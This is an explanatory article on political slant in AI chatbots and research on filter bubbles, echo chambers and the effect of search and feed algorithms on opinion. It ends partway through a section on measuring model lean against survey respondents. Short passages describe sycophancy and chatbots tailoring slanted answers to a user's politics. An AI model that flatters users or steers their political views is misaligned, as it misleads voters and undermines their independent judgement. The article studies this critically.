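# Political bias in language models and its effects on voter opinion, filter bubbles and echo chambers

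## What are political slant, filter bubbles and echo chambers, and why are chatbots linked to them?

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing until it can predict, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. Political slant is a systematic tilt in a model's answers towards one party, ideology or side of an issue. A model's answers to the same question vary, so one lopsided answer may be chance, and only a tilt that recurs counts as slant. Researchers worry about slant because so many people now put questions to a handful of products. Among US adults, 44% use ChatGPT, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation.

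A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. Given a quiz question, it may produce five more instead of an answer, because that is how quizzes look in its training text. Companies therefore add a later stage, called post-training, in which they give the model example answers to imitate and then adjust it towards the kinds of answers that raters score highly. A political slant could enter through the training text, the example answers or the raters' preferences. Post-training may also encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or tell them what they seem to want to hear.

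A chatbot is the product that a company builds around a language model. The company writes standing instructions that the user normally does not see, connects the model to tools such as web search, and often gives it a memory, all of which can affect its answers to political questions. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a group at Princeton University, describes how ChatGPT's memory combines a user's past conversations and uses them to tailor later answers, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. With memory switched off, a model can often still see the user's full name, rough location and some data about how they use the product. Two voters can therefore type the same question and get different answers because the chatbot has different information about them.

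NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a voter in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through a midterm ballot with ChatGPT. Johnson told the chatbot that he usually votes Republican, but votes for a Democrat or a third party if the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. ChatGPT declined to tell him how to vote but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Johnson called it "kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might pick out material that pushes people further the way they already lean, and leave them more confident without their having learned much. Johnson's experience alone cannot test that hypothesis. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, MIT researchers studying the same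 question said it was too early for definite conclusions about systemic bias, though one of them, Adam Berinsky, thought voters should already be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

Batista's worry is older than chatbots. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, popularised the "Daily Me", a virtual newspaper tailored to one reader's tastes. Students at the lab were already building a version called Fishwrap.

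Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw a danger in the same idea. He argued in *Republic.com* (2001) that citizens of a democracy need some shared experiences and need to encounter subjects and opinions they would not have chosen for themselves. He added that people who discuss politics only with those who agree with them tend to end up with more extreme versions of their earlier views. In this account, readers do most of the filtering.

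The internet activist Eli Pariser blamed the software instead. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he described a cycle in which a company works out who its users are and what they like, supplies matching content, and then keeps refining the match. Unlike readers of the Daily Me, who know that their paper is personalized, these users may not know that their content is.

A filter bubble is the narrowed range of information a person sees when a search engine, feed or chatbot automatically selects what to show them. In Pariser's best-known example, he asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" during the 2011 uprising. One friend's first page of results had prominent links to the revolution and another's had none, though neither had asked for different results. The narrowing need not be partisan. In another of Pariser's examples, a search for "BP" gave one person investment news and another person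 news of the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own and become surer of them as a result. For example, a woman who opposes a new housing development might join a neighbourhood group of fellow opponents. Every evening she reads their arguments, adds her own and gets their approval, and after a month she is surer than when she joined. This doesn't require an algorithm, and the group could just as easily meet in a pub. The group is an echo chamber because its members repeat and approve of each other's views, whereas Pariser's two friends each looked at a page of links alone.

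People also narrow their information themselves through selective exposure, which means choosing sources and questions that fit what they already believe. A conservative might read only conservative newspapers, or someone might ask a chatbot why rent control fails rather than whether it does. Selective exposure makes filter bubbles hard to study because a feed that responds to clicks reflects the user's choices as well as the company's. A researcher who finds a one-sided feed still has to work out how much the user's choices contributed.

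The harm that Sunstein and Pariser feared is usually called polarisation, a term that covers two things. Issue polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on policy, such as how far apart Democrats and Republicans stand on immigration. Affective polarisation is dislike of the other party's supporters. The two can change independently. For example, two parties' voters might agree more about taxes than they did ten years ago, yet be less willing to see their children marry someone from the other party.

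Chatbots revived these ideas because they can both filter information and agree with users. Someone using a search engine can scroll down to the low-ranked results, but a chatbot usually gives one composed answer and the user can't see what it omitted, which makes it a rather strong filter. A chatbot also converses, and if it is sycophantic, it can supply the agreement that an echo chamber gets from its members. These similarities are a reason to study whether chatbots create filter bubbles and echo chambers, but they don't show that they do. Research on search engines and social media found much less support for the filter-bubble thesis than its popularity suggests.

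### From a slanted answer to an election result

A slanted chatbot can change who wins an election only if several things happen in order. The chatbot has to produce slanted answers, and voters have to read them. The answers then have to change what those voters think. That change has to last until polling day and be strong enough to alter how they vote or whether they vote. Finally, enough of these changes have to favor the same side, in a close enough race, to change the result.

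Most of a chatbot's potential effect on an election can be lost before it changes the result. Someone may come to prefer one party's tax plan but still vote for the other party for reasons unrelated to tax. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 8% of voters consult a chatbot, and its slant leads one in twenty of them to switch from candidate A to candidate B. That is 0.4% of all voters, and because each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B, the margin moves by 0.8 percentage points. A would still win a race they would otherwise have won by five points, but would lose one they would have won by half a point.

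This calculation assumes a uniform slant, meaning that the chatbot pushes every user the same way. A slant can also be user-matched, favouring the left for left-wing users and the right for right-wing ones, based on the politics that the user has stated or that the model infers. The distinction between these two kinds of slant is probably the most important one in the subject.

In a hypothetical population of two equal groups, 70% of the left-leaning group and 30% of the right-leaning group support a policy, so overall support is 50%. If a uniform slant in favour of the policy raises support by four percentage points in each group, support becomes 74% on the left and 34% on the right. The average rises to 54%, and the gap between the groups stays at 40 points. If the slant is equally strong but matches each user's leaning, support becomes 74% on the left and 26% on the right. The average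 stays at 50%, but the gap grows to 48 points. A researcher who measured only the average would find a four-point effect in the uniform case and none in the matched one.

In practice, a uniform slant can also widen the gap between the parties' supporters, if one side trusts the chatbot and the other dismisses it, or if one side uses it more. A user-matched slant can shift average opinion if the groups differ in size, and it might affect elections by making lukewarm supporters keen enough to vote. The main fear about a uniform slant is still that a company will tip the whole electorate, deliberately or not, while the fear about a user-matched slant is the older one about the Daily Me, that people will mostly see views they already hold.

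Different methods test different parts of this sequence. An audit puts set questions to a system and scores the answers for slant, but it doesn't measure their effect on readers. Researchers mostly use survey experiments to test whether answers change minds. They randomly assign recruited people to messages or conversations and then ask their opinions. A field experiment also assigns people at random, but studies them while they use a product in ordinary life, where they can ignore it, close it or use it for things unrelated to politics.

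The results come in two units that are easy to misread. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If support goes from 50% to 54%, it rises by four percentage points, but that is also an 8% increase relative to where it started, and headlines may report the larger number.

The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out a set of answers is, and researchers use it to compare effects measured on different scales. If five people rate a policy from 1 to 7 and answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the mean is 4. The distances from the mean are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. Their squares average 2, and the square root of 2, about 1.4, is the standard deviation. An effect of 0.1 SD would be a shift of about 0.14 points on the seven-point scale, though no fixed rule converts such a figure into votes. In the Princeton audit of ChatGPT, where raters scored the slant of answers on a seven-point scale,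 the Algorithms+Elections Project equates 0.12 SD with roughly 0.1 points.

### How many people ask chatbots about elections

Estimates of the share of US adults who asked AI chatbots for election information in 2026 range from 8% to 40%. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports the 8% figure, from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults conducted from 12 to 18 October, about three weeks before the midterms. The 40% figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center, two American non-profits. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites both estimates and attributes the difference to how the question is asked.

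Pew asked only about chatbots, a particular set of elections, and what people were doing at the time. The Princeton group describes the 40% as the share who have used AI for election-related information, which could include people who used it for an older election, asked a single question months ago, or used a tool other than a chatbot. This broader question is the most likely explanation for most of the difference, because another broad question gave a similar result. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so at most 44% ever do.

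Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, based on a survey in August 2025, found that 2% of adults got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely. The share who get news this way is therefore 25%, or 9% if those who answered "rarely" are excluded.

The base of a percentage can mislead as well. In its February 2026 survey Pew Research Center (2026) found that 27% of chatbot users get news from chatbots, which comes to 13% of all adults, since only about half of adults use chatbots at all. Journalists slip on this. NPR gave 42% as the share of chatbot users who search for information with them, but in Pew's tables 42% is the share of all adults, and among users it is 86%. Who is in the sample also matters, and so does whether the question is about plans or behaviour: a Change Research survey in May, weighted to represent registered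 voters, found that 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*

Pew's 8% is the better starting point for judging whether chatbots affected the 2026 midterms, because it describes use for those elections shortly before the vote. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the survey, puts this at 15% of chatbot users. About 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots this way, compared with 4% of older adults, so even a uniform slant would reach younger people far more often. Of those who used chatbots for election information, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That 40% amounts to only about 3% of all adults, and the estimate rests on 427 respondents,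 with a margin of error of nearly six points either way.

The number may well grow. Gottfried and colleagues report that chatbot use of any kind rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though Pew changed the wording of its question in between. But in the Verasight poll, 63% said they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for.

These figures don't fully capture exposure, because people also read AI-written text without opening a chatbot. Six in ten adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another tenth were not sure. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, points out that journalists, election officials and campaigns use language models for research and for producing content, and that social media platforms use them for fact-checking and moderation.

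## What did research on search engines and social media find about filter bubbles?

Pariser argued that algorithms narrow the range of news and opinion that people see, and that this narrowing changes what they think. Researchers have mostly tested these two claims separately. Either could be true without the other. For instance, a very one-sided feed might not change its readers' opinions if most of them had already made up their minds.

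### Do algorithms narrow what people see?

The best early evidence came from a study done inside Facebook, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015). The researchers studied 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics in their profiles, and tracked 226,000 links to stories about politics, national news and world affairs over six months from July 2014. They scored each story by the politics of the people who shared it, and called it "cross-cutting" if it came from the side opposite the user's. They counted how many cross-cutting stories remained after each step between a friend sharing a story and the user clicking on it.

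If Facebook users had received stories from random strangers, about 45% of the stories liberals saw and about 40% of those conservatives saw would have been cross-cutting, meaning aligned with the other political side. Among the stories their friends actually shared, the figures were 24% and 35%. Liberals therefore lost nearly half of their cross-cutting news because of whom they knew, before any algorithm ranked it. Facebook's ranking then made a cross-cutting story 8% less likely to appear on a liberal's screen than one that matched the user's politics, and 5% less likely on a conservative's. Among stories that did appear, liberals were 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting one, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

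Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limit their exposure to opposing views more than the algorithm does. That fits the figures for conservatives, but for liberals the ranking reduced exposure slightly more than their choices about what to click did. The ranking also partly reflected users' choices, because it used their earlier clicks. All three researchers worked for Facebook, which had an interest in the answer. The sample is probably a bigger problem, because it included only people who put their politics in their profile. Most people don't, and those who do may have unusual friends and habits.

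Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) collected the data for *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* without a company's cooperation. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved each page of Google results as it appeared on the screen. The researchers collected about 105,000 pages from 276 people around the 2018 midterms and 228,000 pages from 459 people in 2020. They also recorded which results people clicked and which other sites they visited. They scored every news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did.

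People chose more partisan news than Google showed them. In the results Google showed, the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican were 0.062 apart on this scale in 2018 and 0.037 apart in 2020. The gap was 0.106 and 0.096 in the results they clicked, and 0.206 and 0.134 across all their browsing. The 2020 gap in what Google showed was close to the distance between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, while the gap in that year's browsing was about the distance between Fox News and Breitbart.

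The small gap in results also came partly from users' own search terms. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly different sources from independents, but the difference was no longer significant once Robertson and colleagues accounted for those terms. Because their method scores whole sites, two very different stories from the same newspaper get the same score, so it could miss something like Pariser's "Egypt" example if both friends' results had linked to the same newspapers. *Novelty in News Search*, a study of the 2020 US elections, summarises earlier research as showing that fears of filter bubbles in search are overstated, and that search engines can increase the variety of news sources people use. It also mentions some evidence of a modest left lean in Google's results, which wouldn't be a filter bubble because it would affect all users alike.

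Facebook feeds are more one-sided than Google results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on all active adult users in the United States in 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups on their own side, and 14.7% from the other side. The rest came from sources that leaned neither way. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from their own side, which is closer to the usual idea of an echo chamber. But only about 7% of what the median user saw was about politics, and a similar share was news, so even a feed full of like-minded people may be mostly non-political.

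None of those Facebook percentages isolates the algorithm's effect, because users choose their friends and groups. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users switch between two feeds, which made a direct comparison possible. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered these posts, hid some, and added posts from accounts the user didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that each of several hundred users would see in each feed for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026).

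Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in X's algorithmic feed, and liberal posts were 1.0 point more common. Posts from news organisations were 15.5 points less common, a fall of more than half, while posts from political activists were 5.9 points more common. The conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. This looks more like a uniform slant than a filter bubble, which would be expected to move Democrats' feeds left and Republicans' feeds right. For activists' posts, however, the algorithm gave a bigger boost to each user's own side.

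The evidence that algorithms narrow people's political information is rather weak, at least for the search engines and social media platforms studied in these years. Ranking changes what people see, but the narrowing that researchers can attribute to it is small compared with the narrowing that comes from people's own choices.

### Can the order of search results change a vote?

Even if search engines don't create filter bubbles, a company could put one candidate's best coverage at the top for everybody. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested the effects of doing this in five experiments published in 2015. The first used an Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, about whom the American participants knew very little. Participants read short introductions to both candidates, said whom they would vote for, researched the candidates on a mock search engine, and then voted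 again. Everyone had access to the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. One group of 34 saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first, another group of 34 saw those most favourable to Abbott first, and a control group saw a balanced mixture.

Epstein and Robertson report the effect as "vote manipulation power", the percentage increase in votes for the candidate favoured by the order of the search results. Gillard's votes rose from 8 to 22 in the group with the pro-Gillard order, and Abbott's rose from 23 to 24 in the group with the pro-Abbott order. Across both groups, votes for the favoured candidate rose from 31 to 46, an increase of 48.4%. But the net shift was 15 votes among 68 participants, or 22%, and 14 of those 15 votes were for Gillard.

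The next two experiments were the same size and gave 63.3% and 36.7% on this measure. Epstein and Robertson disguised the bias in both by placing one result for the other candidate near the top, and no participant in the third experiment showed any awareness of the bias. An online version with 2,100 Americans gave 37.1%, and people who said they knew little about the candidates were about twice as susceptible as people who said they knew a lot (38.7% against 19.3%).

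The fifth experiment is by far the most realistic. Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election and gave them search results that favoured one of three candidates they already knew well. Vote manipulation power fell to 10.6%. Katharina Zweig examined the underlying counts in *Watching the watchers*, a critique for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch. The favoured candidate gained 29 votes in a group of 709, 16 in a group of 688 and 32 in a group of 753, or between 2% and 4% of each group. Zweig objects that the headline measure adds up shifts towards rival candidates, whereas anyone who really manipulated an election would favour only one of them.

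Zweig also traced the paper's best-known claim, that biased rankings can shift "20% or more" of undecided voters, to the Indian experiment. The shift there was 10.6%, which rose to 19.8% after Epstein and Robertson removed 56 people who had turned against the favoured candidate. They justified this by saying that a search engine could identify people who react this way and show them something else. That may be true, but their experiment didn't test it.

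A shift of 2% to 4% would still decide a close race, but it is unclear whether it would happen outside the laboratory. Participants saw results in a more lopsided order than a company could easily get away with, used no other source during the experiment, and voted again immediately afterwards.

*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) repeated the design with 1,137 Americans on artificial intelligence, fracking, and whether people are born gay. Support for the favoured view rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively, again as a percentage of those who already held it. On artificial intelligence, the number of people who supported the view their ranking favoured rose from 124 to 155 out of 246, an increase of about 13 percentage points. All three experiments admitted only people who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic.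 Together, these studies provide fairly good evidence that the order of search results affects people who are undecided and know little about a topic, but little evidence about anyone else.

### What happens when researchers change a feed?

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing opposing views on Twitter brings people closer together, as it should if one-sided feeds polarise them. In late 2017, the researchers offered Democrats and Republicans 11 dollars to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Participants answered ten policy questions on a seven-point scale before and after the month.

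Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points, or about 0.11 SD, while Democrats' views barely changed. Among the 53 Republicans who answered every weekly question about the posts correctly, the estimated shift was 0.60 points, but this is a small group. Bail and colleagues could not say why Republicans became more conservative after reading the posts. They might have been reacting to the opposing views, to seeing more political content, or to prominent people they disliked who had written the posts.

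Later evidence suggests this backfire was an exception. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts it with a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from outlets on the other political side reduced affective polarisation. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* reports in its title that such news "shows scarce boomerang effects". It seems safest to conclude that opposing views can irritate people in some settings and that a more varied feed does not reliably reduce polarisation.

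The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that replaced the usual algorithm with a chronological feed for some consenting users. According to a 2023 summary by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

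Nyhan and colleagues ran an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users for three months from 24 September 2020. They left the feed algorithm in place but, for the treated group, ranked lower all content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, against 53.7% in the control group. The researchers found no measurable difference between the groups on any of eight measures chosen in advance, including affective polarisation, extremity of views, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction.

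This is probably the most direct test of the echo-chamber idea so far, but it is imperfect. Posts from sources that leaned neither way replaced most of the like-minded posts that were removed, so exposure to the other side rose only modestly. The treated group still saw a good deal of like-minded content and became more likely to react to it. The experiment shows that cutting such content by a third for three months has little effect, but it doesn't rule out an effect from years of exposure. A third experiment in the collaboration reduced the number of reshared posts and also left attitudes unchanged, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andrew Guess.

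Critics of the chronological-feed study focused on its timing. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to suppress misinformation, so the control group's feed did not use the normal algorithm for part of the study. If the measures left less misinformation than usual in that feed, the comparison would make algorithmic feeds look better than they usually are. Guess and colleagues replied that their paper had already acknowledged that a different algorithm or period might have given different results.

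The criticism seems strongest against the finding about untrustworthy content, because that comparison depends directly on what Meta's algorithm was filtering out. It is weaker against the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, because both groups used Meta's algorithm and so both got the emergency version. But the measures may still have removed some of the material most likely to polarise people, which would have left the experiment with less to change. Nyhan and colleagues surveyed attitudes after election day, when the measures were in place.

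Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested the common belief that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers step by step to more extreme material. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they showed real videos on a site that looked like YouTube and varied whether the recommendations were balanced or leaned to one side. Even heavy-handed changes to the recommendations had limited effects on people's policy views. But the sessions were short, and someone who watches slanted videos every evening for a year might respond differently.

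Two experiments on X did find effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how many hostile political posts participants saw, rather than which political side the posts came from. Their browser extension sent each post in a participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. For one week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added extra ones for others. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

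The 1,256 participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American parties. That comparison may overstate the effects, because the intervals around both estimates come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group). The final survey also came a day after the study ended, so how long the changes lasted is unknown. But most participants noticed no change in their feed, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

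Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About three quarters of the participants had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment tested the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

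Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions to the right. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed scored 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed, on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these attitudes. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

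Gauthier and colleagues think this asymmetry comes from the accounts that people follow. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists they came across there, and a chronological feed would still show them those activists' posts if they turned the algorithm off. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these users' chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed for themselves differ from everyone else, perhaps because they like to control what they read, and may react differently to the same posts. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits but acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

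### Why do some experiments find effects and others none?

The results conflict less than their headline findings suggest. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift of 0.12 SD and Bail and colleagues found one of about 0.11 SD. Nyhan and colleagues could exclude only effects of 0.12 SD or more, so their experiment could have missed an effect of 0.1 SD on Facebook in 2020. The comparison is rough because the outcomes weren't identical, but the disagreement is over effects that are at most small for the average user over weeks or months.

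The direction of the switch probably explains part of the rest. Both Meta experiments took something away from people who had used the platforms for years. If the algorithm had already influenced which groups they joined and what they believed, removing it for three months might not undo that. Half of Gauthier's experiment was also a removal, and it found no effect either. Removing the whole platform is a stronger test. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarised, and another in which people who left it before the 2020 election reported fewer net votes for Trump, though the second result missed the threshold set in advance.

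The results also depend on what researchers measured. Party loyalty is an old and stable part of many people's identity, whereas an opinion about a particular investigation or foreign leader may be a few months old. It isn't surprising that X's feed changed the newer opinions but not party loyalty. Dislike of the other party did change in Piccardi's experiment, where the researchers had picked out hostile posts for this purpose. The Meta experiments also reduced uncivil content but didn't change this dislike, most likely because their participants saw less political content. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people with political feeds, and about a third of the posts these participants saw concerned politics or social issues. Nyhan and colleagues found that the share on Facebook was closer to one in fourteen.

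Platform owners also differ in what they want their algorithms to promote. Gauthier and colleagues stress that their result depends on what X's owner wants and on conditions in the summer of 2023. Neither their result nor the Meta results necessarily apply to feeds in general.

The difference in results is hard to explain by length of exposure, since Piccardi's participants changed within a week and Nyhan's hadn't changed after three months. Length might still matter for slower processes, such as building up a list of accounts to follow, but no experiment has lasted for years. Even a longer experiment of this kind would miss effects on society as a whole, because it would change the feeds of scattered individuals while their friends, newspapers and politicians carried on as before. If feeds polarise a country mainly by rewarding politicians and journalists for being more extreme, the treatment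 and control groups are both exposed to the result, and comparing them won't reveal it.

### From ranking other people's posts to writing an answer

Because a chatbot writes its answer instead of selecting from what other people have written, its readers have less chance of noticing a slant. An activist's post on X carries the activist's name, and a Democrat who recognises it can discount the post. Perhaps that's why the shift on X came almost entirely from Republicans and independents. This pattern also means that a feed with a fairly uniform slant may have widened the gap between the parties' supporters. A chatbot's paragraph has no author with known politics, and its slant might consist of one missing argument or a rebuttal that follows only one side's case. Scoring sources by their audience, as Robertson and colleagues did, would not detect this kind of slant.

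The reassuring result about Google also depended on users choosing from a list. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans saw fairly similar lists and then picked different things from them. Someone who reads a single chatbot answer has much less to pick from, so they influence what they see mostly through the question they ask. Search queries are usually only a few words long, yet their wording accounted for some of the difference in what people saw. A chatbot user may reveal much more, as Adam Johnson did when he told ChatGPT how he usually votes. Because that gives the system far more to adapt to, the absence of a bubble in search results in 2020 is weak evidence about chatbots.

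The closest test in the search literature doesn't clearly show that one confident answer persuades more than a list of links. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, 208 people used a mock search engine with biased results, and 213 others saw similar results with a biased answer in a box at the top. Vote manipulation power was 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had the box did click on about a fifth fewer results. But the list was already biased in the same direction, which left the box little to add. The experiment didn't test what happens when the answer replaces the list.

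The finding most likely to apply to chatbots is that people are easier to persuade when they know little and have no firm view. It held for search rankings about candidates and, among people without strong views, about other issues, and it doesn't seem to depend on results appearing as a list. It suggests that a slanted chatbot would have more effect in a race for county commissioner than in one for president.

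The mechanism that Gauthier and colleagues propose for X applies less well to chatbots. A chatbot has no accounts to follow, so its users don't build up a lasting supply of partisan posts. Its memory of earlier conversations might have a similar effect, but the results on X don't show whether it does. A typical chatbot answer is also not much like the posts that Piccardi and colleagues moved up or down in users' feeds. A polite but slanted answer might change opinions on policy without changing hostility between parties, much as X's feed did. A study that measured only affective polarisation would miss that change.

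Researchers can more easily test what happens when people start using chatbots than they could with social media feeds. By 2020, it was hard to find Americans whom social media had not already influenced, so most experiments could only test the effect of removing some part of it. About half of US adults still don't use chatbots, so researchers can give a chatbot to some of them and see what changes.

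## Do language models lean politically, and how can anyone tell?

Most language models lean left when researchers make them take sides on contested American questions. How far they lean is much less certain because it depends on the test. In some tests outside the United States, the lean largely disappears. Researchers have given models political quizzes, compared their answers with those of survey respondents, had them vote on real laws, and asked readers to judge what they write.

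### Political quizzes

The best-known quiz is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one, with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give two scores, one from left to right on economics and one from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions.

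Chatbots often don't answer in this format unless told to. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the statements and the four options without requiring them to pick one. Even the most compliant model gave a usable answer only about three quarters of the time, and four of the ten never did. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 63 argued for both sides and only six were refusals. Researchers usually deal with this by adding an instruction such as "you have to pick one of the four options". Röttger and colleagues object that the side a model takes only when forced is poor evidence of a political leaning.

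The forced answers were also unstable. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the researchers asked for its "thoughts" on the statement, and disagreed when they asked for its "view". Small wording changes like this across the whole quiz could move a model further than the gap between the quiz's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When the researchers asked for a blog post or opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing with 19 of the 62 statements. Most of the switches on economic questions were to the right.

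Röttger and colleagues tested how rewording affected two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. The wording changed how far left the models scored, but both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording.

Newer models are more consistent. Antipov (2026), in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, a Russian news report, describes a political quiz that 16 leading models took dozens of times. Changing the order and wording of the questions barely affected the results, and 15 of the 16 consistently scored on the left. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites another study in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in scores and the phrasing less than 2%.

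This largely answers the objection that quiz scores are unstable, at least for ranking models against each other, but not the objection that the quizzes are unrealistic, since few people ask a chatbot to strongly agree or disagree with a slogan. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test by pointing out that models lean the same way on many quizzes. That is good evidence of the lean's direction, but if all the quizzes force a choice, they may all exaggerate its size.

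### Distance from Democrats and Republicans

A quiz score also depends on where the quiz's designers put the centre. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, argues that every political orientation test has a calibration bias. For example, if a quiz words its statements so that most people come out left of centre, a model that answers like the average person will too. Researchers can avoid this by comparing a model's answers with those of real people.

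Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys that thousands of Americans had answered. Language models work by predicting text, so the researchers could ask each model a question and record the probability it gave to each answer choice. They then compared these probabilities with the share of respondents who picked each answer, both overall and within 60 groups, including Democrats and Republicans.

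The comparison has to take account of the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that answers "not at all". The normalised Wasserstein distance captures this. For a question with K ordered options, let M(k) be the share of the model's answers that fall within the first k options, and let G(k) be the same share for the group. The distance is then:

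D = ( |M(1) − G(1)| + |M(2) − G(2)| + … + |M(K−1) − G(K−1)| ) / (K − 1)

The measure is 0 when the model's answers and the group's are spread identically along the scale, and 1 when all the model's answers are at one end and all the group's are at the other.

Suppose a question has four options, running from the most left-wing answer to the most right-wing. A model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Among Democrats the shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and among Republicans they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Adding these up from the left gives the cumulative shares:

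| | First option | First two | First three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Democrats | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Republicans | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The model differs from Democrats by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, an average distance of about 0.13. It differs from Republicans by 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, an average distance of about 0.53, so it is closer to Democrats. It is also further from Republicans than Democrats are, since the two parties are 0.4 apart.

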